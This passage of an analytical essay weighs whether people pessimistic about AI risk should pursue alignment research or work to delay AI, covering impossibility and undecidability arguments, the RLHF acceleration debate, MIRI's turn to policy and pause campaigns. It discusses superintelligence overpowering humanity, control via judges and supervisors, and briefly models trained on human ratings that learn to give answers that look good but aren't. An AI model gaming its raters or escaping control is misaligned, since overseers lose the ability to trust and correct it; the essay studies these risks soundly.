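Thorstad thinks the best escape is the "time of perils" hypothesis, an idea he traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan. Risk is high now, but it will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. Suppose that the perils last *N* centuries, counting this one, and that the safe future after them is worth *S*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth

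*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *S*

The first part never exceeds one century, so an astronomical value must come from the second part. If the perils end with this century, the formula reduces to *fr*(*v* + *S*). With a later risk of 0.1% per century, *S* is 999*v*, and raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% is worth ten centuries instead of one year. But if the next century also carries a 99% risk, the same improvement is worth only about a tenth of a century. Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20% chance of death on each day of a weekend with one who faces it every day for a year. The first person should spend heavily on surviving, while the second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

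Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, examines several reasons to expect a short period of danger and finds them weak. Humanity may grow wiser, but nobody has explained how that would cut the risk by a large factor. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but new technology also brings new risks. Colonies on other planets would protect people from asteroids but would do little against a hostile superintelligence. Thorstad limits his verdict to arguments "which do not appeal to AI", so it does not cover the possibility that AI itself ends the danger.

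An AI pessimist can use that gap. She already believes that a superintelligence could overpower humanity, so she can reasonably think an aligned one could guard against engineered plagues and rival machines. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that even a modest credence in such an outcome keeps the value high. In the example above, a 10% chance that surviving this century leads to lasting safety still makes the extra percentage point worth about one century, a hundred times its value under constant risk. A commenter objected that this adds assumptions which people who don't believe in superintelligence will reject. That is true, but the objection doesn't apply to a near-certain pessimist about AI, who already believes in superintelligence.

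She cannot assume lasting safety, though, since rival governments with aligned superintelligences might still destroy each other. Ending the time of perils would probably also take a political settlement, or a single power strong enough to impose one. A halt to AI development would do even less to end it, because the danger returns if the halt breaks down. If the chance of a breakdown is 1% each year, the halt has only a 37% chance of lasting a century. A halt could still save the people now alive and might give researchers time to solve alignment, but on its own it extends the time of perils.

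The larger the future a pessimist counts to justify alignment research, the more her reasoning resembles that of Pascal's mugger. *Contra Thorstad* starts from an estimate of 10^52 future people, gives it a 0.01% chance of being right, and concludes that reducing extinction risk by 1 in 10^20 would still add 10^28 lives. Such numbers would justify almost any research, including work that is far less likely to help than the mugger is to be telling the truth. A pessimist who gives humanity a 1% chance of survival can justify research without them, but one who gives it a one-in-a-million chance has to count future generations, since otherwise she would do more good by donating to malaria prevention.

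## The case for stopping technical research

A pessimist who gives alignment a 1% chance can still justify research that raises that chance. She has a reason to stop if she thinks that nothing could raise it, or that the research does more harm than good. If she thinks only that research is too slow, that is a reason to want more time. Some researchers think that aligning a superintelligence is impossible in principle. Others think that alignment research hastens dangerous AI, or that it makes dangerous AI look safe.

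### Whether control is impossible

The best-known advocate of impossibility is Roman Yampolskiy. Computer scientists usually check that a problem isn't unsolvable before they invest in it, and Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, complains that nobody has done this for the control of superintelligence. He distinguishes four kinds of control by how a self-driving car might treat a passenger who says "Please stop the car!":

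- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that she wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order, and takes her to the gym because it expects exercise to do her good.

Yampolskiy argues that none of these offers both complete safety and complete control. Explicit control fails when someone gives the order "Disobey!", because nothing the car does can carry it out. Delegated control leaves the decisions to the machine instead of people. People may not be safe either, since a machine that acts on what a wiser humanity would want might impose values that people today would reject. The two middle kinds trade some safety for some control without guaranteeing either.

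The "Disobey!" paradox shows only that no machine can obey every possible order, and a car that ignores a contradictory order hurts nobody. A reply in the discussion *Is AI alignment impossible* suggests that control as Yampolskiy describes it may be impossible even though people can build AI that makes the future much better. Yampolskiy accepts that a system with limited autonomy could be very beneficial and carry only a limited risk. His case for despair also depends on the claim that partial safety is not enough when the danger is extinction.

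He explained why in a September interview with the podcast The Great Simplification (2026). A controlled superintelligence would have to be a "perpetual safety machine" that never makes a fatal mistake, no matter how much it improves itself or who tampers with it. He thinks such a machine is as impossible as perpetual motion, and he wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence rather than a pause.

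A constant risk does eventually make failure nearly certain. At 1% a year, a system has only about a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years. But the risk need not be constant. If it is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that, the chance that the system ever fails is only about 2%. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky accordingly requires an impossibility proof to show that an AI cannot keep its goals stable through many rounds of self-modification with a low cumulative chance of failure. Yampolskiy has not shown this. His own remedy, a permanent ban, would also fail his test, because it too must never be broken. One reply to the essay *Designing for perpetual control* extends the point to human civilisation, which has to avoid self-destruction indefinitely.

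### What undecidability rules out

A more technical argument comes from the theory of computation. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this to safety. Suppose a checker could tell, for every program, whether it would ever do harm. Given any harmless program, someone could write a new one that runs it and then does something harmful. The new program does harm only if the old one stops, so the checker could solve Turing's problem, which is impossible. Henry Gordon Rice published a more general theorem in 1953, which shows that no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

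An engineer, however, needs to check only the program she has written. Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk made this point in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They noted that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Alfonseca and colleagues had tried to preempt this objection by assuming that a superintelligence might run any program as part of its work. The researchers answered that a superintelligence's designers could build it not to do so.

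*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) accepts Rice's theorem and looks for ways to design around it. If engineers start with components they have proved safe, and combine them only in ways that preserve safety, they can build an unlimited number of safe systems. An ordinary neural network also performs a fixed amount of computation for each answer, so in principle someone could test it on every possible input. This is impractical because even a 1,000-bit input, about 125 characters of plain text, has more than 10^300 possible values.

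Melo and colleagues' less demanding proposal is to add a judge, a program that inspects each output and replaces any bad one with a harmless default. The combined system is then aligned by the judge's standard. They concede that the main difficulty is writing a judge that recognises harm. With a superintelligence, this is Hubinger's outer alignment problem again, because a judge less capable than the system may approve a plan whose danger it cannot detect.

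Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that a general AI would change after its designers finished it. He grants that people can verify one fixed system at one moment, but proves that no algorithm can always tell whether a safe system will still be safe after it next modifies itself. Adding a supervisor doesn't help, because any supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself be a general AI that needs supervision. He concludes that a safety certificate can remain valid only if the system's behaviour has stopped evolving.

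This theorem, too, is about a procedure that gives the right answer in every case. A system could instead accept only changes that come with a checkable proof of safety. It would reject many harmless but unproven improvements, but it would never accept a harmful one, provided that its designers had defined harm correctly. Gumbau Mezquita says that methods of this sort each give up some generality, speed or exactness. That is a real drawback, but a system that forgoes some improvements might still far exceed the best humans at almost everything.

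Undecidability rules out a universal test that could certify any model a training run produces, but it does not rule out a superintelligence designed for verification. CSER also warns that complex programs can have unintended consequences for practical reasons. A pessimist can reasonably think that nobody will build a verifiable superintelligence in time, but that conclusion does not follow from Turing's or Rice's theorems.

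### An argument from natural selection

Remmelt Ellen tries to show that even an AI with good goals would eventually kill everyone. Ellen (2023), in *The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?*, credits the reasoning to his mentor Forrest Landry. It runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI that no longer needs people has to maintain and replace its own parts, and run the mines and factories that supply them.
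2. To keep the side effects safe, it has to detect them, model them, predict where they will lead, compare the result with its goals and correct any problem. Every stage misses something, and small errors can grow.
3. Some of the effects that it misses will happen to help the parts that caused them survive and multiply. Those parts become more common whatever the AI intends. Efforts to remove dangerous variants leave behind the ones that are hardest to detect.
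4. Machines and people need different conditions. Chip production requires temperatures above 1,400 °C, for instance, while human bodies need something near room temperature. The environment therefore changes to suit machines until people cannot live in it.

By Landry's estimate, this would take less than 500 years.

Ellen says that his post contains no formal reasoning, and there is a gap between the second step and the fourth, because imperfect control doesn't mean that the lethal effects are the ones that escape control. A thermostat cannot track every molecule of air, yet it keeps a room habitable. Ellen calls temperature a misleading example, because machines would need innumerable other conditions that nobody could monitor. But the AI would mainly have to monitor the conditions that people need, and it could respond when any of them worsened. The third step also requires the parts to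 vary as they multiply. Ellen stresses that standardised hardware lets machines copy code consistently, which would give selection less variation to act on, although an AI that keeps learning would create new variation.

In the discussion of *The Control Problem*, a commenter called the scenario plausible but not logically inevitable. He pointed out that most Hindus in India have refused for generations to eat cattle, despite the incentive, and suggested that a superintelligence might keep to its values even more reliably. Ellen replied that human societies are a poor guide to self-sufficient machines, and that practical unsolvability would be reason enough to restrict AI. That might well justify restricting AI, but it doesn't support stopping research, because a problem that seems unsolvable only in practice may still be worth studying.

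A pessimist may still give these arguments some weight. If she is 90% sure that alignment is impossible, research is worth a tenth as much as it would be if she knew alignment was possible. Research is worth nothing only if she is certain, and Yampolskiy has not always sounded certain. The philosopher Tamlyn Hunt argued in *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, published in Scientific American, that imperfect safety measures merely enable reckless development. Yampolskiy told him that research might raise the chance of controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%. Hunt thought an increase from one in a trillion to two in a trillion was more likely, and Yampolskiy replied that this still left a chance.

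Raising the odds of a controlled superintelligence from 1% to 2% would be ample reason to do technical research. By September 2026, Yampolskiy was comparing those odds to the odds of a perpetual motion machine, which he put at zero. Only this later estimate of zero supports stopping the research.

Even someone who accepted the case for stopping would have a reason to continue technical work on whether alignment is possible. Ellen suggests that funders spend a few million dollars on this question. Christiano, whom Yampolskiy quotes, thinks a proof of impossibility would make it easier for everyone to agree not to build dangerous AI, since nobody wants an unaligned system.

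### Whether alignment research speeds up AI

The usual example of alignment research that did harm is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers. Developers train a second model to predict those judgements, then train the first to give answers that the second scores highly. Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He saw it as a first step towards supervising systems whose work people cannot judge unaided. It also made models much more pleasant to use, and OpenAI used it in ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its release.

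Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) defends this research. His most prominent critic in the discussion was Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared. Habryka argued that RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling AI, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was free and easy to use, at a time when the public had not noticed how good language models had become. In his view, developers could have achieved much the same by training the model on examples of good conversation instead.

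Habryka later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, as evidence against this. It seemed to have been trained without RLHF, and he judged it commercially unviable. But the account of its training was an outsider's guess, so the comparison is weak evidence.

Habryka and Christiano also estimated the size of the effect. Habryka valued ChatGPT's impact at about $10 billion of extra investment, and guessed that the world was investing $200–500 billion a year in AI. Christiano could accept an increase of 2–5%, which he thought might bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. His overall estimate for the release of ChatGPT was one to four weeks. Habryka thought the extra investment sped up powerful AI three to five times as much per dollar as average, which would turn Christiano's one or two weeks into three to ten. Christiano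 guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had an effect of a few days. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* and its comments present all these figures as guesses, but the two disagree only by weeks.

How much a few weeks matter depends on what people would have gained from them. The invented researcher discussed earlier gives alignment a 1% chance on the present course and 80% after a fifty-year halt. If the chance rises steadily over the fifty years, losing four weeks lowers it by about 0.12 percentage points. Because she expects nearly everyone to die, she should also count the four weeks of life that people lose, which is about 0.19% of the forty years an average person might otherwise have left. A method that brings superintelligence forward by four weeks therefore has to raise the chance of survival by about 0.3 points to make up for both losses. From a starting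 point of 1%, that is roughly 0.4 bits, a great deal for one method. If the method brings superintelligence forward by four days instead, it needs to add only about 0.04 points.

Counting every lost week equally may overstate the harm of losing time early. Christiano expects most useful safety work to happen once researchers can study systems that are close to dangerous, so a week lost early would matter less than a week lost near the end. He also argues that holding back RLHF would have left people underestimating AI for longer, and investment would then have risen more abruptly.

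The research may have done no harm if somebody else would have developed RLHF anyway, but one commenter replied that in that case it did no good either. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, and in a different way, matters. This seems right, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit. A researcher who takes credit for making a safety method available two years early must also accept responsibility for bringing forward the products that depend on it.

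### Whether solving visible problems gives false assurance

Research could also do harm without making AI more capable, by solving problems that would otherwise delay deployment. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, distinguishes legible safety problems, which company leaders and policymakers can understand, from illegible ones, which they can't. They are unlikely to allow an AI to be deployed while a legible problem remains unsolved, but they may well allow it while an illegible one remains, because they don't recognise the problem.

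Suppose researchers need five years to solve a visible problem and ten to solve a hidden one. Leaders deploy once the visible problem is solved, when the hidden one is only half solved. If more researchers join the visible problem and finish it in three years, leaders deploy two years sooner, with less of the hidden problem solved. If those researchers instead convince leaders that the hidden problem is real, leaders wait the full ten years until it is solved. Wei Dai concludes that work on highly visible problems has low or even negative value for preventing extinction, while making a hidden problem visible is "almost as good as solving it".

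His examples of legible problems include models that help terrorists build biological weapons. He left examples of hidden problems out of the post because readers would probably dismiss any of them as not a real problem. His list in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* includes the danger that AI systems will be bad at philosophy and so lead people into disastrous mistakes.

The argument also applies to MIRI's campaign for a halt. Wei Dai thinks MIRI focuses too much on AI takeover caused by misalignment. If someone then made a breakthrough in alignment, the public would see no further reason to wait, even though other dangers remained.

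Several commenters doubted that leaders wait for solutions even to problems they understand. One observed that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Wei Dai replied that his argument still holds for any problems that would delay deployment. The argument remains valid on that reading, but it applies to fewer problems. If a company would release a model without fixing a fault, then fixing it makes the model safer and doesn't bring the release forward.

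Christiano had answered a similar charge in 2023, arguing that developers without RLHF would have used cruder methods to hide the same faults, so withholding it would not have driven them to look for deeper solutions. This is plausible for faults that annoy customers, since companies have good reason to patch those anyway. He also thinks researchers often have to solve an easy problem before they can progress on a hard one. Wei Dai discusses this defence and asks whether any less visible problems remain that researchers could work on more safely.

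John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, worried less about false confidence than about side effects. He argued that progress on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse, and RLHF is his main example. Raters reward answers that look good, so a model may learn to produce answers that look good but aren't. Christiano accepts that this can happen but points out that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or train one with weak raters and have stronger raters check the results, which makes the failure easier to study.

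### Which research each argument condemns

The impossibility argument condemns every attempt to align a superintelligence. The other two condemn some kinds of research and spare others:

| Kind of research | If the worry is speeding up AI | If the worry is false assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Training from human feedback | Condemned, since it makes models easier to sell | Condemned where it fixes only visible faults |
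| Control of possibly misaligned models | Largely condemned, since its aim is to get useful work from them | Condemned if the safeguards persuade leaders to deploy |
| Interpretability | Condemned where it helps developers build stronger models | Spared where it reveals hidden problems |
| Deliberately misaligned "model organisms" | Mostly spared, unless building them requires new capabilities | Spared, since they make a danger visible |
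| Theory of agents and goals | Mostly spared, unless AI developers can use it | Spared where it addresses problems that leaders overlook |
| Study of whether alignment is possible | Spared | Spared |

Where people work also affects which problems they address. A commenter on *Problems I've tried to legibilize* thought that alignment work inside AI companies would almost by definition address legible problems, except when people were trying to show their colleagues the illegible ones.

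Neither argument requires near-certain pessimism. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% could accept both, since she would also be worse off if she had less time or trusted an unsafe system. A near-certain pessimist who accepts them has a reason to change what she works on. To give up technical research altogether, she would also have to believe that alignment is impossible, or that none of the kinds of research exempt from these arguments would help.

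## The case for buying time instead

A pessimist who thinks that research is too slow can try to give it more time. In November 2022, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez proposed that 40–60% of alignment researchers work on buying time, up from about 20% by their estimate. They expected AGI (AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can) within 5 to 15 years, and they thought current approaches to aligning it would probably fail. Until a few months before the proposal, they had urged nearly every technically minded person they met to work on the hardest parts of alignment.

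### What a day of delay is worth

Their main argument is a multiplication. If somebody delays dangerous AI by a year, every alignment researcher gets an extra year. Suppose that *n* years remain and that *p* researchers of equal ability are at work. One more researcher who spends those years on alignment adds *n* researcher-years. If she spends them winning a delay of *m* years, the others add *m* × *p*. Buying time is the better choice when

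*m* × *p* > *n*

With 300 researchers and a ten-year career, she breaks even if she adds 10/300 of a year, or about 12 days. That lengthens the remaining time by one part in 300. If only one year remained, 1.2 days would be enough, but she would have only that year to gain them.

Someone trying to delay powerful AI shouldn't assume that she can manage 12 days over a career, even though that sounds like very little. Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI forward by only a few days, and he was pushing in a direction that companies wanted to go.

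The calculation also covers only one person's choice, and the result changes when a large part of the field moves. Suppose the field has 300 people. Larsen and colleagues thought that about 80% of alignment researchers, or 240 people, were working directly on the problem, and they wanted roughly 50%, or 150. In ten years, 240 people supply 2,400 researcher-years. A group of 150 needs sixteen years to match that, so the 90 who leave must gain six more years in total, an average of 24 days each. The first to leave needs to gain only 15 days, but the last needs to gain 39 because fewer colleagues remain to use the time.

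Larsen and colleagues roughly estimated that an hour spent buying time would yield 1.5 to 5 quality-adjusted hours of research. If every hour counted equally, each ten-year career spent buying time would produce a delay of about 18 to 61 days. They were already revising the estimate when they published it.

### Late time and the people who should buy it

Two refinements make the proposal look better. The first is that some years are worth more to alignment research than others. Suppose a company is about to deploy a dangerous system, a test reveals the danger, and the company stops and warns its rivals. By then there are more researchers, they know more, they can see clearly which design they have to align, and they can use AI assistants. Larsen and colleagues thought that such assistants might make a year of alignment research five to ten times as valuable as a year in 2022. If each extra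 year is worth five, the 90 people who leave research need to gain 1.2 years instead of six.

A general slowdown today buys less of this late time and could even use some up. If careful companies slow down now and lose their lead, they will be less able to stop when stopping matters most. A MIRI-style pessimist may also doubt the fivefold figure. If few people can tell a sound alignment proposal from a fatal one, assistants that write proposals faster may not help much.

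The second refinement is that who should leave depends on how productive they are at research. Larsen and colleagues thought that the best alignment researchers might be more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one. If the 90 people who leave were producing only 5% of the field's useful work, the rest could make up the loss in about six months, so each leaver would need to gain only about two days. But if someone who leaves would have been 50 times as productive as the average, she would need to gain about 20 months by herself.

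The proposal therefore depends on sorting people correctly. Its three proposers wanted anyone with a fair chance of being exceptional to stay in research, and thought that 6 to 12 months of trying would often show who had that chance. They also admitted that it is extremely hard to tell who among the top tenth of junior researchers will become exceptional. One commenter added that influence over other people may be as unevenly spread as research talent, so a mediocre researcher could easily be a mediocre persuader too.

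### Research done to persuade

People can buy time without leaving research. Larsen and colleagues thought the arrival date of AGI depends largely on how worried people at AI companies are and whether they have something practical to do about it. Research can help with both.

One of their examples is a paper by Lauro Langosco on goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI agent appears to learn one goal during training but learns another. Another is Alex Turner's mathematical work on why many different goals give an agent reasons to seek power. Theorists had already proposed both ideas, but the papers turned them into results that ordinary machine-learning researchers could examine. A third is a team under Beth Barnes that was designing tests for dangerous behaviour, hoping that an alarming result would lead a company to hold a model back. That team later became METR, whose report on Anthropic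 changed many people's forecasts in November 2026.

Work of this kind blurs the distinction between research and buying time. A commenter guessed that nearly half of the field was already buying time by the proposal's definition, since safety staff at companies can persuade colleagues not to deploy something dangerous. This is good news for a near-certain pessimist, because an experiment can help win a delay even if it brings nobody closer to aligning a superintelligence. Wei Dai recommends something similar when he asks researchers to make hidden problems visible.

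But research meant to persuade can backfire. Habryka complained in the comments that efforts to fit alignment arguments into machine-learning papers had "somewhat reliably produced terrible papers" and left readers with false ideas, such as that OpenAI had already aligned its language models. Also, if researchers publish only the experiments that alarm people, company scientists will notice and have good reason to discount the results.

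### One person against thirty thousand

The multiplier matters only if she can win some delay, and a cruder estimate suggests she might win very little. Suppose that 30,000 people are working to advance AI, and that one person working against them cancels the work of one of them. She then slows progress by one part in 30,000, which is a hundredth of the one part in 300 she needed. Over a ten-year career, she would win about three hours of delay.

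The break-even point depends only on the number of alignment researchers and the years remaining, so the 30,000 don't affect it. But how many days she can win surely depends on how many people, and how much money, are pushing the other way. The 30,000 may also make alignment research less likely to succeed, but they have more reason to resist her than to resist an alignment researcher. A company might gladly adopt a cheap method that makes its models safe, whereas a delay costs it money.

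A better objection is to the assumption that she cancels just one person. *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026) puts the number of technical experts who know how to pursue superintelligence at only a few thousand. If the number is 3,000, her shortfall drops from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10. Those experts also need extremely complex hardware that costs tens of billions of dollars, and governments can control hardware more easily than ideas. A law would bind all the experts at once, and the state would enforce it, so a campaigner's effect would be a share in a small chance of a large delay.

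Suppose 100 campaigners together raise the chance of a thirty-year halt by ten percentage points. The expected delay is three years, or about 11 days per campaigner, which is very close to the break-even point. If it takes 1,000 campaigners to do the same, each adds about one day, and any of them who could have been an average alignment researcher would have contributed more by doing research. Most of the 1,000 probably could not have done that job, so the comparison hardly matters for them.

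### If alignment needs fifty years

Counting researcher-years treats 300 people working for thirty years as equal to 9,000 people working for one year, which can't be right if each discovery depends on the one before. It also values every extra day equally, although a near-certain pessimist thinks the field will miss by a wide margin.

A model of the shortfall suits her beliefs better. Suppose that alignment needs fifty years of work at the present pace, and that dangerous AI is 5 to 15 years away. If *s* is the speed of research compared with today, *T* is the number of years remaining and *D* is the delay, researchers succeed when

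*s* × (*T* + *D*) ≥ 50

| Years remaining | Speed-up needed with no delay | Delay needed at the present speed | Delay needed if research doubles in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3.3 times | 35 years | 10 years |
| 5 | 10 times | 45 years | 20 years |
| 2 | 25 times | 48 years | 23 years |

If this is right, neither a 12-day delay nor an ordinary research career achieves anything by itself. A short delay is useful mainly if it leads to a longer one, for instance by giving governments time to learn how to verify a treaty. Research also keeps some value, because doubling its speed shortens the delay needed by 25 years in every row.

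The figure of fifty years is uncertain. If it could be anything from five to a hundred, any given month has some chance of making the difference, just as uncertainty smoothed out the step in Cotton-Barratt's model. The 12-day calculation therefore appeals most to people who think the field may come close. Someone confident that it will miss by decades needs a delay of decades, and has to consider whether that is achievable.

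### How MIRI changed course

MIRI has gone further in this direction than any other research group, after several earlier changes of plan. By MIRI's own account, its founders set out in 2000 to create smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this was completely wrong, and by about 2003 the institute had turned to alignment. From 2013 it focused on mathematical foundations, and in 2017 it began a programme with more engineering. In December 2020, Soares wrote that the 2017 programme had "largely failed". The institute spent the next two years looking for a better plan and explaining its outlook to other researchers.

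In January 2024 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. One of his two main reasons was that MIRI had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. Those models made it more plausible that developers could reach world-destroying AI with few or no new ideas.

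Meanwhile, MIRI had become more hopeful about persuading people. Yudkowsky had called in TIME for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and his article was the magazine's most-visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a Senate forum that Bourgon attended, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests for their p(doom).

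None of this made MIRI optimistic. MIRI described its policy efforts as "very unlikely to save us" and defended them on the ground that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to work. It set itself three objectives:

- **Policy:** make it more likely that the major governments agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems far better and can keep them out of reckless hands.
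- **Communications:** explain the danger to a broad audience, chiefly in support of the policy work.
- **Research:** keep a range of projects going, including technical alignment research and studies that help with the other two objectives.

If governments would not agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later.

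Soares and Yudkowsky went further than MIRI's position and held that people should not attempt technical alignment at all at their current level of intelligence, and should first find ways to make people smarter. But their colleague Lisa Thiergart thought research was what MIRI could do best in the medium to long term. She expected more from giving regulators and company leaders well-grounded technical evidence than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

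MIRI kept some alignment research, but not much. In its December fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) described two main teams, communications and governance, and added that it still supported "a small amount" of in-house alignment research. Its middle estimate of 2026 spending was about $8 million, including $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, a category that also covers most of the governance work. MIRI's *Research* page now describes alignment as "a fairly small part of our activities".

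Lack of money does not seem to be why MIRI's leaders have not pursued more alignment research. The 2025 fundraiser brought in $3.4 million against a target of $6 million, but MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports two further gifts, $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. Together, the fundraiser and the two gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

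MIRI's public position has also hardened, and it now holds that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development until somebody has solved alignment. Its governance researchers have drafted an international agreement to do this and, according to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), had six new papers ready for a conference by the middle of the year. In October, MIRI updated a memo that collects statements by Chinese officials that they are willing to engage on AI governance. The memo is a response to Americans who assume that China would never agree.

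### Whether people can slow a technology down

Many people who worry about AI long dismissed slowing it down as unrealistic. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, accuses them of a double standard because they had spent fifteen years trying to design a godlike machine of perfect goodness, but thought it too ambitious to persuade people not to build a dangerous one. She thinks it far from obvious that slowing down is harder than designing the good machine, though she doesn't claim it is easy.

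Grace also disputes the idea that valuable technologies arrive whatever people do. Her examples of technologies that people have held back include nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s until the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Cloning and genetic enhancement might make a country more competitive, but hardly any country pursues them, and no treaty was needed to stop them. Even without deliberate restraint, small obstacles can delay progress for years. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

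The cases show that restraint is common, and the strep A ban lasted about as long as the delay in the first row of the table. But one American regulator could impose that ban alone, while a halt to AI would need at least the United States and China. No industry was spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on cloning, as one is on AI. Cloning also disgusts many people and a helpful chatbot doesn't, so campaigners against AI have to rely more on fear.

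Grace also thinks people who worry about AI tend to treat every force as either irresistible or worthless, so they dismiss any delay that can't last forever. The fifty-year estimate may tempt people into the same mistake. Someone who needs 45 years would be wrong to reject a plan that offers two, unless she is certain of the 45.

### How much delay campaigners can win now

The time left for campaigning now looks very short. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows down. Its main evidence is METR's report on how far AI has automated research inside Anthropic. Jurkovic put his median for AGI at around the end of 2027 in a note added on 17 November to *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*.

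He infers that, in a substantial share of the futures where the leading company fails to solve alignment while AI is rapidly improving itself, people can avoid catastrophe only by pausing or slowing sharply within the next 6 to 12 months. Most non-technical people in AI safety, he thinks, are doing work that will pay off too late. He recommends three courses to them:

- press the AI companies to pause or slow down without waiting for any government;
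- lobby California for a law or an executive order with the same effect;
- lobby Congress or the Trump administration, but only if there is an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face break-in within six months.

Jurkovic favours having technical people outside the AI companies measure AI progress and investigate incidents, which would help prepare for a pause and provide evidence for one. He still wants some people to work on alignment and control in case superintelligence arrives soon anyway.

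His condition on federal lobbying implies that he does not expect ordinary politics to deliver a pause in time. The November elections only partly change that. The Democrats won both houses of Congress and will take control in January. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis in Transformer (2026), concludes that strong AI legislation has become much more likely, and that groups campaigning for AI safety did well while the industry's groups did poorly. But it found little sign that AI had decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, and any bill would still need President Trump's signature. The new Congress would have to pass an unprecedented law within months to meet Jurkovic's deadline.

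States have moved faster, though they have asked for much less. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and from 1 January 2027 New York will require reports within 72 hours. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the first state law to require annual independent audits, which start in 2028, the year Jurkovic thinks superintelligence may arrive. Such rules could prepare the way for a halt by alerting people to a danger, but they do not impose one. Thiergart's doubts about substantial regulation within three years look sound so far.

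The companies' record is not much more encouraging. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and critics cited that decision in a public statement against the company in November (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). A promise that a company can withdraw when it becomes burdensome is weak support for a plan that leaves governments out. However, Anthropic made that decision before the summer's break-ins and METR's report, and opinion near the top of the industry has since shifted somewhat. Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board, has called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state (Mowshowitz, *Quickly, There's No Time*, 2026).

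Public opinion may be the campaigners' best asset. Wiblin reports that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but do not yet consider the issue extremely important. He thinks the US government would have little difficulty stopping the race if that were its top priority, which suggests that the obstacle, at least within one country, is political will rather than means. Gates (2026), a former full-time campaigner, argues in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that groups trying to mobilise the public have had far too little money, and that new funding would help if it came within weeks. Gates concedes that such work takes time, which Jurkovic thinks campaigners do not have.

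An international halt looks further off. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagree about how soon AI will outperform every human expert, but they agree that Americans who think a global treaty will be necessary should stop antagonising China.

The break-even calculation gives a rough idea of a short pause's value. Suppose that one year remains, and that 100 people who could have been average alignment researchers campaign for a six-month pause instead. If 300 researchers would benefit, the campaigners must raise the chance of that pause by about 67 percentage points to break even. If late time counts five times as much, they need about 13 points. If the field has also grown to 1,500 researchers, they need fewer than three. A well-run campaign at a moment of public alarm seems able to raise the chance by three points,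 but not by 67.

The evidence so far suggests that a pause of some months may be possible, but a halt of decades seems remote. A pessimist who thinks alignment is fifty years away has to hope that a short pause will lead to a long one. The case for moving people out of research has weakened in one respect since 2022, when Larsen and colleagues thought buying time was badly neglected. Herd and cousin_it (2026) observe in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* that both kinds of work now receive substantial money and effort. They began their debate with different views of the right balance and ended it much closer together.

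### Whether delay could make things worse

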